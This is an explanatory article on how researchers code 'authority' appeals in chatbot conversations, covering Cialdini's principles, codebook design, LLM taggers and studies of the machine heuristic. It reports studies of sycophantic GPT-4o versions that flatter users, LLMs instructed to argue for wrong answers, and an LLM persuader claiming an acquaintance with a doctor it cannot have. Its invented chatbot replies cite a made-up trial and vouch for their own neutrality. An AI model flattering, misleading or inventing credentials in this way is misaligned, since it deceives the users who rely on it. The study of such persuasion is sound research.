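# Coding authority appeals when the persuader is a chatbot

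## What does "authority" mean in persuasion coding, and why is a chatbot a hard case?

Persuasion coding means labelling the messages in a transcript with the persuasive tactics they contain, using fixed definitions. Researchers have used it on police negotiations and charity appeals, and they now use it on conversations between people and chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs). "Authority" is one of the standard labels. It goes back to the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* describes how readily people follow experts and people in charge. In coding, an authority appeal is a statement that relies on who says it or who supports it to be believable. Researchers developed the label for human persuaders, and it is hard to apply to a chatbot.

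Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether magnesium helps with sleep. The reply below is an invention, and so is the trial in it:

> A 2019 trial of 400 adults found that people who took magnesium at night fell asleep sooner than people who took a placebo. Magnesium will improve your sleep. I have nothing to sell and no side to take, so you are getting the evidence as it stands.

Under the text, the app shows a row of four links, each with the logo of a medical journal or a hospital.

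The sentence about the trial is the most obvious one to code as authority, because it relies on third-party authority, meaning an expert, study or institution other than the speaker. But a study is also evidence, so a coder could reasonably code the sentence as reasoning instead. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) scores persuaders' messages for logic, emotion and authority. It gives "big studies show it" as an example of logic, while its example of authority involves an emergency-room doctor.

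The chatbot states very confidently that magnesium will improve your sleep, but cites nobody. Its remark about having nothing to sell is self-claimed expertise, which covers any statement in which the chatbot offers its own knowledge, training, neutrality or credentials as a reason to believe it. The links aren't part of any sentence, and the coder never sees them if the researcher saved the conversation as plain text.

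### How researchers code a transcript

Coders first choose a unit, the stretch of text that receives a label. It can be a sentence, a turn (everything one speaker writes before the other replies) or a whole conversation, and the choice changes the result. If the unit is a sentence, the magnesium reply might get one authority label for the trial and another for the claim of neutrality. If the unit is a turn, the reply gets a single "yes", which doesn't distinguish citing a study from vouching for oneself unless the scheme has separate labels for them. If the unit is a conversation, one such reply among twenty counts the same as twenty. Moore and colleagues reduce the problem by grading each persuader turn from 0 (absent) to 2 (dominant) on each of their three dimensions.

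The codebook comes next. It defines each label and gives examples, exclusions and rules for close cases. Some researchers take their labels from a theory such as Cialdini's. Others derive them from the transcripts, which is called open coding. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used open coding on conversations between people and their advisors.

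Codebooks usually need revision once annotators apply them to real conversation. Henry Gilbert's 2010 master's thesis, summarized in AcaWiki's *Persuasion detection in conversation*, is an early example. Three annotators coded 37 police transcripts turn by turn, using Cialdini's principles plus a "reason" label. They had such trouble with "reason" that Gilbert dropped it, added an "other" category, rewrote the definitions and ran a second round. Dropping "reason" also affects the "authority" label, which becomes the closest fit for a cited study when a codebook has no label for reasoning.

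Several people then apply the codebook without seeing one another's labels. Researchers report how closely the labels match, known as inter-rater agreement, usually with a statistic that corrects for chance matches. They also need a rule for handling disagreements. In *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), four researchers judged chatbot responses for Cialdini's six original principles, and a principle counted as present when at least three of them saw it.

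Coding long transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers now often leave this last step to an LLM tagger, a language model that applies the codebook in place of a human coder. They usually compare the tagger's labels with people's on a sample before using it on the full set. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority labels of nine to eleven people per sentence, on 300 sentences. The label closest to authority was "credible sources", which the human majority gave to 52 sentences. GPT-4o gave it to 30 of those and to 6 others. If the same pattern held in the full set of sentences, the tagger would undercount appeals to sources by almost a third.

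Other checks are less rigorous. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), language models sorted 10,600 persuader turns from charity dialogues into 41 strategies, and one expert confirmed 84 labels out of a sample of 100. The expert reviewed labels the models had already assigned, which is an easier test to pass than blind coding. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, checked its LLM judge against the primary researcher's coding. A judge that passes such a test reproduces one person's reading of the codebook, including any oversights.

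### What Cialdini meant by authority

Cialdini arrived at his six principles, one of which is authority, by participant observation among marketers, fund raisers and salespeople, asking which techniques their trades taught and used. His book argues, mostly sensibly, that following parents, teachers, doctors and judges is a good shortcut because they tend to know more than the people they advise. Because the shortcut works so often, people take it without thinking, and then they respond to signs of authority whether or not the authority is real.

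His favourite illustration is a long-running coffee commercial in which the actor Robert Young warned viewers about caffeine. Young had no medical training, but the commercial sold coffee because he had played a doctor on television.

Cialdini sorts the signs of authority into titles, clothes and trappings. For titles, he cites an experiment in which a researcher phoned 22 nurses' stations, called himself a hospital physician and ordered a drug at twice the maximum daily dose printed on its container. In 95 percent of cases the nurse set off to give it before an observer stepped in. For clothes, he cites the psychologist Leonard Bickman, who had a young man stop pedestrians and tell them to give a stranger a dime for the parking meter. When the man wore ordinary clothes, 42 percent complied, compared with 92 percent when he wore a security guard's uniform. Trappings are possessions such as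 expensive cars. Half the motorists stuck behind a luxury car at a green light never honked. Diplomas also signal authority. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *The gentle science of persuasion, part five* (2007), Cialdini describes studying the certificates on the wall of a doctor's waiting room.

The word "authority" covers two different things. Margin Notes' *Authority*, an unsigned summary of the chapter in a newer edition of *Influence*, credits Cialdini with distinguishing being *in* authority, which gets compliance through position, from being *an* authority, which gets it through expertise. In the summary's example, a personal letter from a chief executive asking bankers to donate a day's salary persuaded 12 percent of them, against 5 percent for a standard letter. The chief executive had both kinds of authority, as the bankers' boss and as someone well informed about the charities.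 Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which are central to the chapter, rely mostly on position. A researcher in charge of the session told volunteers to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks, and about two thirds of them went to the maximum.

An ordinary chatbot has no position over the user and cannot fire, arrest or fail anyone. It can have the standing of an expert, so the second sense of authority, expertise, is nearly always the relevant one for chatbot transcripts. A codebook that defines authority partly through rank or command therefore covers a case that will seldom come up.

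It is less clear whose expertise counts. Cialdini told Thought Economics, an interview site, that authority is about knowledge and credentials "on the part of the communicator". In Awesome at Your Job's *How to Persuade with the Seven Universal Principles of Influence*, a podcast interview, he talks instead about testimonials from outside experts, which he would put at the top of a message. A coder could therefore follow Cialdini faithfully and look either at what the chatbot claims about itself or at whom it cites.

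### Words, sources and circumstances

A persuader's authority doesn't always show up in a transcript. In Bickman's parking-meter experiment, the young man spoke the same words with and without the uniform, so a coder would give the two transcripts identical labels, even though the request worked more than twice as well with the uniform. A transcript of the nurses' experiment would show the authority, because it lay entirely in a spoken title.

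A source cue is anything that indicates who or what is speaking, such as a uniform or a chatbot's name at the top of the window, whether or not the message mentions it. Message content is what the speaker asserts and the reasons given. Jones and colleagues came close to separating the two. Some of their participants saw only a static hint that the LLM assistant gives A as the correct answer, which combines a source cue with a verdict but no reasons. Full conversations with the LLM persuaded people substantially more often, so the source cue cannot account for the whole effect.

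Their comparison of human and LLM advisors is harder to interpret. Participants followed the LLM 83 percent of the time and the human 65 percent, but each advisor wrote its own messages, so the gap could come from either the source or the content.

Wording also carries source cues. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text, treats credibility signals in a writer's choice of language as shortcuts that shape trust independently of the argument. For example, clinical vocabulary can make the magnesium reply sound like a doctor's without adding any facts about magnesium. So a coder cannot separate source from content just by asking whether something is in the text.

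Coders also need to distinguish tactics from conditions. A tactic is something the speaker does at some point in the conversation and could have left out, while a condition is true of the whole encounter. The speaker being a chatbot is a condition. If the chatbot writes "I have nothing to sell and no side to take", that sentence is a tactic, even though its persuasiveness may depend on the speaker being a chatbot. Readers might well find the same sentence less convincing from a pharmacist.

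If coders label a condition such as being a machine as authority wherever it holds, every chatbot turn gets the label, and the label no longer separates one turn from another. To measure a condition's effect, researchers have to vary it between groups, as Jones and colleagues did with the type of advisor and how often it had been right. Moore and colleagues guard against confusing the two by telling their tagger not to assume credibility that the speaker has not built in the message. Under that rule, the tagger can count a chatbot's claim of neutrality as an authority appeal, but not the mere fact that it is a machine.

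The rule keeps the counts clean, but it has the uniform problem again, because a low authority score doesn't show how much authority the reader gave the chatbot.

### An authority appeal may be perfectly good evidence

Saying that a chatbot "used authority" in 40 percent of its messages doesn't accuse it of anything, though readers may think it does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves them able to weigh these. Manipulation gets around their reasoning by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information.

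Authority is hard to place on either side of that line, because Cialdini treats it as a shortcut. He would deny that every appeal to an expert exploits that shortcut. In Farnam Street's interview *Robert Cialdini*, he argues that the principles work because they normally steer people correctly, and that people are probably well advised to follow the experts. His book offers two questions for telling sound appeals from exploitative ones: is the authority truly an expert on the matter at hand, and how truthful is that expert likely to be here? Robert Young fails the expertise question. A real cardiologist whom a drug company pays for her endorsement may pass it but still do badly on truthfulness.

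Coders can't tell from the transcript whether the magnesium trial exists or whether it found what the reply reports. The sentence about the trial is useful information if both are true, but it misrepresents the evidence if the trial doesn't exist. Coders using a codebook based only on wording would give the sentence the same label in either case, so the label records a form of argument, not whether anyone did wrong.

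Counting suspect wording also doesn't measure how much damage followed. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, a change of belief or behaviour that leaves the person worse off. In experiments with 10,101 participants, they found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

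### Four routes to authority

A human persuader's authority usually depends on their background, such as a medical degree or a hospital job, which others can check. A chatbot can gain authority in at least four ways, which leave very different traces in a transcript.

A chatbot may have some authority before it writes a word, because it is a machine. Many researchers think people apply a rule of thumb, the machine heuristic, that machines are more objective or accurate than people. This authority comes from how people see the source, so the text need not contain any sign of it.

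A chatbot can also make claims about itself, as the magnesium reply does. These claims are easy to find in a transcript but hard to assess. A reader would answer Cialdini's question about expertise by checking credentials, but a chatbot has no licence or career to check. His question about truthfulness is also hard to answer, because "I have nothing to sell" may be true of the model and false of the company that runs it.

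Tone and citations also suggest authority. The unhedged verdict on magnesium sounds like it comes from someone who knows the subject, and citing a trial makes the writer seem to have read the literature. A language model can produce both without the knowledge that a human writer would normally have.

Coders are most likely to miss the route of presentation, which includes the links, logos, badges and layout around the answer. When a podcast interviewer asked Cialdini about books that carry endorsements from twenty other authors, he thought that nobody reads all twenty but that having them helps anyway. A row of links that no reader opens could work the same way. But while a con artist picks his own suit, a company's designers decide how a chatbot's answers look, so a coder has to decide who the speaker is before calling the links a tactic.

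## Do people treat a chatbot as an objective source?

People often see machines as neutral, but much more readily for some messages than for others. The main theory of why they do so is the MAIN model, which the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008. MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four aspects of an interface that can affect whether people believe what they read on it. Agency matters most for chatbots, because it concerns who or what the reader takes the source to be.

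*AI Agency in Fact-Checking* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the machine heuristic, a shortcut in which readers judge a message by what they already believe about machines. A cue, such as a byline that names an AI, brings that belief to mind. The positive belief is that machines are objective, accurate and unbiased, and the negative one is that they are too mechanical for anything that needs nuance or empathy. One person can hold both beliefs, and trust a chatbot to compare mortgage rates but not to settle a family quarrel.

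### Holding the belief and having it triggered

In 2024, Yang and Sundar published a scale for measuring the machine heuristic. Whatever scale researchers use, they need to separate whether a person believes that machines are objective from whether anything on the screen brought that belief to mind. Someone can hold the belief and still read a chatbot's answer without thinking of it.

*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 291 US adults on fact-checkers that flag misinformation. The fact-checker was either an AI or a human, and it reached its verdict from evidence, from features typical of fake news, or by a method it didn't explain. How much people trusted it depended on how strongly the interface triggered two thoughts: that an algorithm is more objective and precise than a person, and that it lacks human judgement.

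People understood the evidence-based method better than the feature-based one, but it was also more likely to make them think that machines lack judgement. Perhaps people see weighing evidence as a human job. If so, a chatbot that cites a study may gain authority from the study but lose some by reminding the reader that a machine picked it.

Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, measured how strongly 233 people endorsed the machine heuristic and showed them a short tweet, accurate or inaccurate, on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible, objective and accurate, and as less biased. But in the full sample, ratings did not differ significantly between the journalist and the bot. A difference appeared only among people who scored high on the heuristic. Because that analysis was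 post hoc, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

People who believed in the objectivity of machines also tended to find the source credible, which is odd because many people in the sample were rating a human. This may be because the questionnaire partly measures how trusting people are in general. Jung and colleagues suggest instead that people still notice whether a source is human or AI but no longer judge it differently for that reason. Either way, evidence that many people endorse the heuristic doesn't establish that they find a chatbot more credible than a person.

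### Messages that oppose the reader's view

The best evidence that people treat chatbots as neutral comes from four experiments in *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025), with 2,116 participants in total. In each experiment, participants read the same message arguing against their own position, but the researchers told some that an AI had written it and others that it came from a human source.

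Two of the experiments used a message about universal healthcare. The human source was another study participant in one and an expert on the topic in the other. The table gives readers' average ratings of each source.

| Readers' rating of the source | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
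| Intent on persuading | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

Cialdini's account of titles suggests that calling someone an expert should add authority. Surprisingly, readers found the expert less informative than ChatGPT and much more intent on persuading them. A healthcare expert who argues against your view of healthcare probably looks like a campaigner. The expert seems to have done badly on truthfulness, which is one of Cialdini's two tests, along with expertise.

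The other two experiments compared the AI with sources that seem less objective. In one, people read a message about vaccination from either Bard, then Google's chatbot, or a social media influencer. They were more open to the opposing view when it came from Bard, and more willing to share it and look for more information. In the other, a message about gun control came from either PaLM 2, a Google language model, or an advocacy group. Readers of the PaLM 2 version felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side (40.5 against 36.0 on a feeling thermometer). But few people expect an advocacy group to be neutral, so this result may reflect distrust of advocates more than trust in machines.

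These also mostly measure how people felt about the message. Lu and colleagues report evidence that the AI source changed attitudes, but they describe it as preliminary.

Lan and colleagues found something similar among people who are prone to conspiracy theories. In an experiment with 506 participants, they varied whether a human or an AI had written a conspiracy-theory news story and whether a human or an AI had fact-checked it. Among people with a strong conspiratorial outlook, an AI fact-checker was associated with a stronger intention to correct the misinformation, through the positive machine heuristic. The researchers suggest that these people distrust human motives in particular, which makes a machine seem relatively trustworthy.

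### Labels that lower credibility

Research on computer advice was already divided before chatbots became common. Jones and colleagues summarize it using the terms algorithm aversion, which means trusting a computer's advice less than would be rational, and algorithm appreciation, the opposite tendency, which can lead people to trust it too much.

In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) survey studies that put different source labels on identical text, and report that people commonly find the text less persuasive when it is labelled as coming from an AI. In one of these studies, Teigen and colleagues found that readers judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one, especially when the label called the human an expert. Schneiders and colleagues found that people were more willing to act on legal advice from an LLM than from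 a lawyer when they didn't know the source, but not when the advice was labelled with its source.

A lower opinion of the source doesn't always affect what people plan to do. Böhm and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found that people rated a source as less competent when they learned it was an AI, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. Matz and colleagues found hardly any penalty when an LLM had tailored the message to the reader's personality.

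In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether source labels affect how well people spot bad reasoning. They gave 505 people 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalization or an appeal to authority. Each person saw either the same source label on every comment or no label at all. Regardless of the label, humans had written all the comments with AI assistance. Both measures in the table use five-point scales.

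| Label on the comments | Rated logic of comments with a fallacy | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

A label that put a human first made bad arguments look better, while the AI label scored about the same as no label, so this isn't evidence of a penalty for AI. Comments without a fallacy got similar ratings under every label. According to Noels and colleagues, Zhang and Gosline saw a similar pattern with advertisements, where revealing who had written each one raised people's opinion of the human-made ones.

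People who saw the two human-first labels also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which suggests that they checked less carefully. If people had relied on the positive machine heuristic, the AI label should have had that effect.

Nahar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gallegos and colleagues whose title states that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't reduce their persuasive effects. Meta-analyses of machine-written news, which pool the results of many studies, also suggest that the average effect is small. Lan and colleagues discuss two of them. One found a slight loss of credibility for automated authors. In the other, experiments favoured human authors, while descriptive studies favoured machines.

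### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably whether readers have a reason to suspect the human of having an agenda. Lu and colleagues used healthcare, vaccination and gun control, and always showed readers a message that opposed their own view. Seeming neutral is a large advantage on such subjects. Nahar and colleagues picked fairly neutral stories, on subjects such as culture and digital rights, and screened out political bias. Readers had little reason to suspect a human commenter, so a machine's supposed neutrality gave it no advantage. This also fits the earlier research on fact-checking. Lan and colleagues report that AI tends to have an advantage over humans when a topic invites people to defend their identity or existing beliefs.

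The choice of human source also matters, even within a single topic such as vaccination. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, an AI did better than a social media influencer. Karinshak and colleagues, in a study that Noels and colleagues survey, found that people clearly preferred vaccine messages from human authorities such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to messages from an AI. People may find an AI more trustworthy than an influencer but less trustworthy than a public health agency.

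Researchers also measure different things. Lu and colleagues asked how biased the source seemed, while Teigen and colleagues asked how persuasive the arguments were. A message can seem less biased and also less persuasive, so neither rating measures "authority" in general.

People's existing beliefs about machines can also hide effects. If an AI label makes a source more credible to some readers and less credible to others, the average may show no effect. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, the label seemed to help among conspiracy-minded participants. These beliefs may also be changing as people get used to chatbots, so experiments with Bard and PaLM 2 may not predict how people see current systems.

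The label experiments are also limited because they mostly use one-way text. Someone who opens a chatbot already knows what it is and has chosen to ask it, and the chatbot can answer their objections. It's unclear how much this exchange adds. Of the experiments that Noels and colleagues survey, one large one found conversation substantially more persuasive than a static message, but two others found no advantage. A penalty for an AI byline on a paragraph is therefore weak evidence of how much a person relies on a chatbot after talking to it.

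### Calling a flattering chatbot objective

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards the participants wrote their impressions of the model in their own words.

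Users of the flattering version described it as "objective" and "fair", and as offering guidance "free from bias". Mentions of objectivity were about as common among users of the other version. Before users typed anything, the researchers had instructed one version to approve of them and the other to disapprove, so neither was objective.

This looks like the machine heuristic, in that users may have expected neutrality and then reported finding it. But tone could also explain the result, because the researchers told both versions to be polite, respectful and empathic, and a measured tone can sound impartial whatever the verdict. There was also no human advisor for comparison, and people may well call a friend fair for agreeing with them.

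Flattery also made people trust the model more. Users rated the flattering version 8 percent higher than the critical version for capability and reliability, and 9 percent higher for moral qualities such as truthfulness and integrity. So if users found a chatbot objective, a coder can't infer that it gave them a balanced view.

### Relying on a chatbot that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues measured whether people acted on a chatbot's advice. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the advisor was an LLM that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the condition, it could be right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. The researchers warned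 participants in the instructions that the advisor might not always be correct.

The result depended on whether participants learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second experiment, they didn't. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, they switched to the advisor's answer 90 percent of the time if the advisor had always been right and 89 percent of the time if it had always been wrong.

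The third experiment was a harder test, because the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. On that question, the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, it persuaded 48 percent of the people it had already misled four times and 38 percent of those it had always advised correctly, but the difference was not significant. With feedback, it persuaded only 21 percent of the people it had misled, compared with 67 percent of those it had advised correctly.

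In the second experiment, even without feedback, people estimated that the always-wrong advisor had made more false statements than the always-right one, but they relied on it just as much. How much people trust an advisor can differ from how much they rely on it, so a researcher can't learn how often people follow a chatbot by asking them how objective it seems.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and falls when people see failures. Reliance was high from the first question, but the researchers measured it after the first conversation, when participants had already read the advisor's arguments. The high reliance may show that people trusted the advisor from the start, or that the advisor argued well.

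The static hints in the third experiment, which gave the LLM's answer without reasons, come closer to testing the effect of the source alone. When participants got only hints and no feedback, 16 to 19 percent of them gave up the correct answer they had been most confident about, compared with about 3 percent expected by chance. So an AI's answer does have some influence even without reasons. It's hard to say how much of that influence comes from the source being a machine, because no group saw the same answer from a person. The instructions also called the assistant "experimental", which may have made it sound less dependable than an ordinary chatbot.

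### Comparing LLM and human advisors

In the fourth experiment, people followed the LLM 83 percent of the time and human advisors 65 percent of the time. In first conversations where the advisor disagreed with the participant, the LLM already succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the humans.

The study's design doesn't support the conclusion that people trust machines more than people. The researchers called every advisor "an advisor" and didn't say which kind it was. The human advisors were other participants, with no special knowledge of the questions. The researchers randomly assigned them an answer to defend, and in 48 percent of conversations it differed from the advisor's own answer. The LLM was OpenAI's GPT-5, and its typical message was about four times as long as a human's. The study therefore compared a fluent, well-informed LLM with amateurs who often had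 to argue for something they didn't believe.

Leaving out the labels didn't hide the source either, since 94 percent of the people who talked to the LLM worked out that it was an AI. Knowing this may have added to any effect of the LLM's better explanations.

Of the participants who talked to a human advisor, 53 percent thought they had been talking to an AI. If believing that a source is a machine makes people more willing to follow it, these participants should have followed their advisor more often than the rest did. There was no significant difference, with success rates of 51 and 47 percent in the two groups. This points towards content as the explanation, but the evidence is weak because the researchers didn't assign the guesses at random. Someone might guess "AI" because the advisor's messages seemed stilted, and stilted messages may persuade less.

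A better test would use the same LLM for every conversation and tell half the participants that a person was writing. The messages would have to be shorter and arrive more slowly to make that believable. Until someone runs such a test, the 18-point gap is evidence about GPT-5 as an advisor, but it doesn't separate the effect of who participants thought was writing from the effect of what the messages said.

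Another result from the fourth experiment might reflect beliefs about machines. The LLM's success rate on the last question was 90 percent if it had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51 and 45 percent, which is not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may think of LLMs as more deterministic, so past accuracy seems a better guide to the next answer. But they also suggest that the human advisors gave such poor explanations that being right earned them little credit.

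People seem to stop believing that a machine has no agenda once they have seen it fail. In the first experiment, feedback showed participants when the advisor was wrong. Those whose advisor was always wrong thought it about as likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them as that it had made honest mistakes (5.9 and 5.7 on a seven-point scale). Outside a laboratory, people rarely get such quick and clear feedback, because they tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

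A count of authority appeals would capture little of this reliance. Jones and colleagues found such appeals in only 6 percent of conversations across the four experiments.

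## Whose authority do existing codebooks count?

Jones and colleagues may have found few authority appeals partly because they counted only appeals to third parties. A chatbot that vouched for its own knowledge in every conversation might not have raised their count. Other researchers instead count what speakers claim about themselves, and some put both kinds of appeal under one label.

Readers can easily miss these differences because researchers often put the full definition in an appendix, as part of the prompt for an LLM tagger. The main text may give only the label "authority", "credibility" or "ethos" (Aristotle's term for persuasion through the speaker's character).

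### Appeals to other people and institutions

Jones and colleagues define authority as "appeals to experts, research, or institutions". Their tagger's prompt adds three examples: "pilots confirm", "NASA research" and "mathematically proven". Pilots and NASA are third parties, but "mathematically proven" doesn't refer to any person or institution. Perhaps they treat it as authority because it relies on the prestige of mathematics without showing any actual mathematics. They have other labels for actual calculations and for mathematical arguments in everyday language.

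They also have a "principle" label for references to scientific or logical principles such as the Coriolis effect. Someone who has never heard of the Coriolis effect probably takes it on trust, much as they would take NASA's word, so another researcher might well count the reference as an appeal to authority. That choice would matter a lot, because the tagger found appeals to principles in 31 percent of conversations with an LLM persuader and appeals to authority in 6.5 percent.

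The labels for authority and deception can overlap. The prompt lists "pilots confirm" as an example of authority and a longer version, "pilots confirm this view frequently", as an example of a false statement. A tagger that follows the prompt should therefore apply both labels to an invented appeal to pilots.

The scheme has no label for a persuader's own credentials. Its "personal" label covers questions about the other person's experiences and hobbies, so "I teach physics" would probably get no label. Persuaders may have rarely vouched for themselves, since the quiz questions gave them little reason to do so when they could explain the answer. Jones and colleagues also started with 50 candidate strategies drawn from transcripts and dropped those that their human coders never marked or couldn't apply reliably, so a label for self-claims could have been among those dropped.

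The European Commission's glossary of persuasion techniques also focuses on third parties. It defines appealing to authority as supporting a claim with "the opinion of an authority, expert, or important figure" and lists it under justification, the giving of reasons. An important figure needn't know anything about the subject, so this definition could cover Robert Young's coffee commercial. "Opinion" fits a quoted professor better than a measurement from a study, so a coder who took the word literally might leave out the NASA research that Jones and colleagues use as a standard example.

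### The speaker's own credibility

Moore and colleagues define ethos as "attempts to build the speaker's credibility, trustworthiness, or authority". An attempt counts only if speakers present themselves as expert, experienced, high in status or morally reliable. The cues in the tagger's prompt include "As a doctor...", "I have no stake in this..." and claims to have worked in a field for twenty years or to have always been honest.

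This covers both of Cialdini's tests, expertise and truthfulness. Jones and colleagues' definition covers claims about knowledge only when the knowledge belongs to someone like a pilot or NASA. It doesn't obviously cover a persuader's claim to be honest or impartial.

Moore and colleagues count other people's expertise only if the speaker clearly uses it to boost their own credibility, and exclude it when it is "mere support". The coder therefore has to work out what a citation is for. "NASA found that naps help" supports a claim about naps, while "I've read all the NASA research on naps" boosts the speaker's credibility. Chatbots can easily do both in one sentence, as in "Based on my review of the research, naps help." The coder could give that sentence a 1 on the scale from 0 to 2, but the prompt has no rule for sentences that do both.

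This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the example of ethos in the paper's main text, in which the speaker reports what an emergency-room doctor told them. The expertise is the doctor's, so a strict coder might score the line 0, though it could still count if knowing such a doctor makes the speaker look well informed. The persuaders in the study's experiments with people were LLMs. If one of them wrote the line, no doctor had told it anything, and the chatbot claimed both an expert's support and a personal acquaintance that it couldn't have had.

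The prompt's two worked examples, a message about dating and a campaign slogan, don't help with such cases because both score 0 for ethos. The tagger gets a list of cues but no complete message that should score 1 or 2.

The definition also lets a speaker build the credibility of "a close identity they speak for", which is hard to apply to chatbots. For a human, that identity might be a profession or an employer. If a hospital's chatbot writes "our cardiologists recommend a nap", it may be speaking for the hospital, and so making a claim about its own side, or it may just be citing doctors, as any other chatbot could. Jones and colleagues' coders could count the sentence in both cases, because it appeals to experts. Moore and colleagues' tagger first has to decide how close a chatbot is to the organisation that runs it.

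### Both kinds under one label

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) defines ethos more widely, as credibility that comes from "personal experience, professional expertise, or reference to authoritative sources". The paper studies replies on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

They give the tagger two examples. Someone who has lived next to a pipeline since childhood warns about fracking, and someone else trusts a man's predictions about climate change because he won a Nobel Prize. The first speaker relies on their own experience and the second on another person's reputation, but both get the same label. Researchers therefore can't use the labels to find out how often people vouched for themselves.

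Neither example is a clear case of expertise. Someone who lives beside a pipeline is a witness to its effects, but not necessarily an expert on fracking. The other example leaves out which Nobel Prize the man won, and a prize for literature would be little evidence that he understands the climate. To record real expertise, a coder would need more information than the definition requires.

Chen and colleagues let one reply have several labels, so a reply that cites evidence can be tagged as both authority and reasoning. But the border between the two is still unclear. One of their examples of logos is the claim that a candidate will probably win because he is the favourite "according to the polls". Here they treat polling data as evidence, but they count a reference to an authoritative source as ethos.

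In practice, well over nine in ten replies with an ethos label also had a logos label. Only 0.2 percent of replies had ethos alone, while 15.4 percent had ethos and logos, and another 15.2 percent had ethos, logos and pathos. Some of this overlap must come from the length of forum replies, which can include a personal story in one paragraph and statistics in the next. The overlap doesn't show that the tagger gave both labels to the same sentence.

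*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, the study of donation dialogues, groups the labels "credibility appeal", "expertise" and "authority" under "Authority / Expertise". The main tagger gave "credibility appeal" to 683 turns and each of the other two labels to 7. A reader who looked up only "authority" would conclude that almost nobody used it, even though the group accounts for 697 turns.

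"Credibility" is also a vague word in a conversation about charity. The persuaders were asking for money for Save the Children, so the credibility that mattered most may have been the charity's, not their own or an outside expert's. A chatbot that praises the company behind it would raise a similar question about whose credibility counts.

The tagger could give each turn only one label, and it chose the group before the strategy. If a persuader cited evidence from a respected source, the tagger first had to choose between the authority group and the rational appeals group. The researchers give rational appeals and credibility appeals as an example of labels on which their models diverged. Henry Gilbert's annotators, who coded police transcripts, could instead mark several kinds of persuasion in one utterance and rank them by importance, according to AcaWiki's summary.

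### Coding the same three sentences

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a nap before driving at night. The reply contains three sentences, all invented for this example:

- **NASA study:** "A NASA study found that pilots were more alert after a short nap."
- **Medical training:** "My training included thousands of medical texts, so I know what tiredness does to the brain."
- **No stake:** "I have no stake in whether you nap."

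The table gives a reading of whether each sentence counts as authority, or as ethos where the researchers use that term. "Undecided" means two careful coders could follow the definition and still disagree.

| Sentence | Jones and colleagues | Moore and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA study | Yes | No | Yes |
| Medical training | Undecided, probably no | Yes | Undecided, probably yes |
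| No stake | No | Yes | Undecided, probably no |

The NASA sentence is easy to code under Jones and colleagues' codebook, which uses "NASA research" as an example. Under Chen and colleagues' codebook, NASA is an authoritative source, and the sentence would probably also get a logos label because it reports evidence. Under Moore and colleagues' definition, the chatbot is using someone else's expertise as support, so the sentence scores 0 for ethos and counts towards logos instead.

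The chatbot presents itself as knowledgeable in the sentence about medical training. Moore and colleagues' cues mention professional and lived expertise, which a chatbot doesn't have, but their broader wording covers any speaker who claims to be an expert. Jones and colleagues don't say the expert must be someone other than the speaker, and medical texts could loosely count as research. But the chatbot cites no particular text, and none of their examples include people vouching for themselves.

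Chen and colleagues' definition could cover the chatbot's training on medical texts in two ways. A coder might treat the training as the chatbot's equivalent of professional expertise, or treat the texts as authoritative sources. Two coders could therefore give the same label for different reasons and seem to agree about what the chatbot was doing when they didn't.

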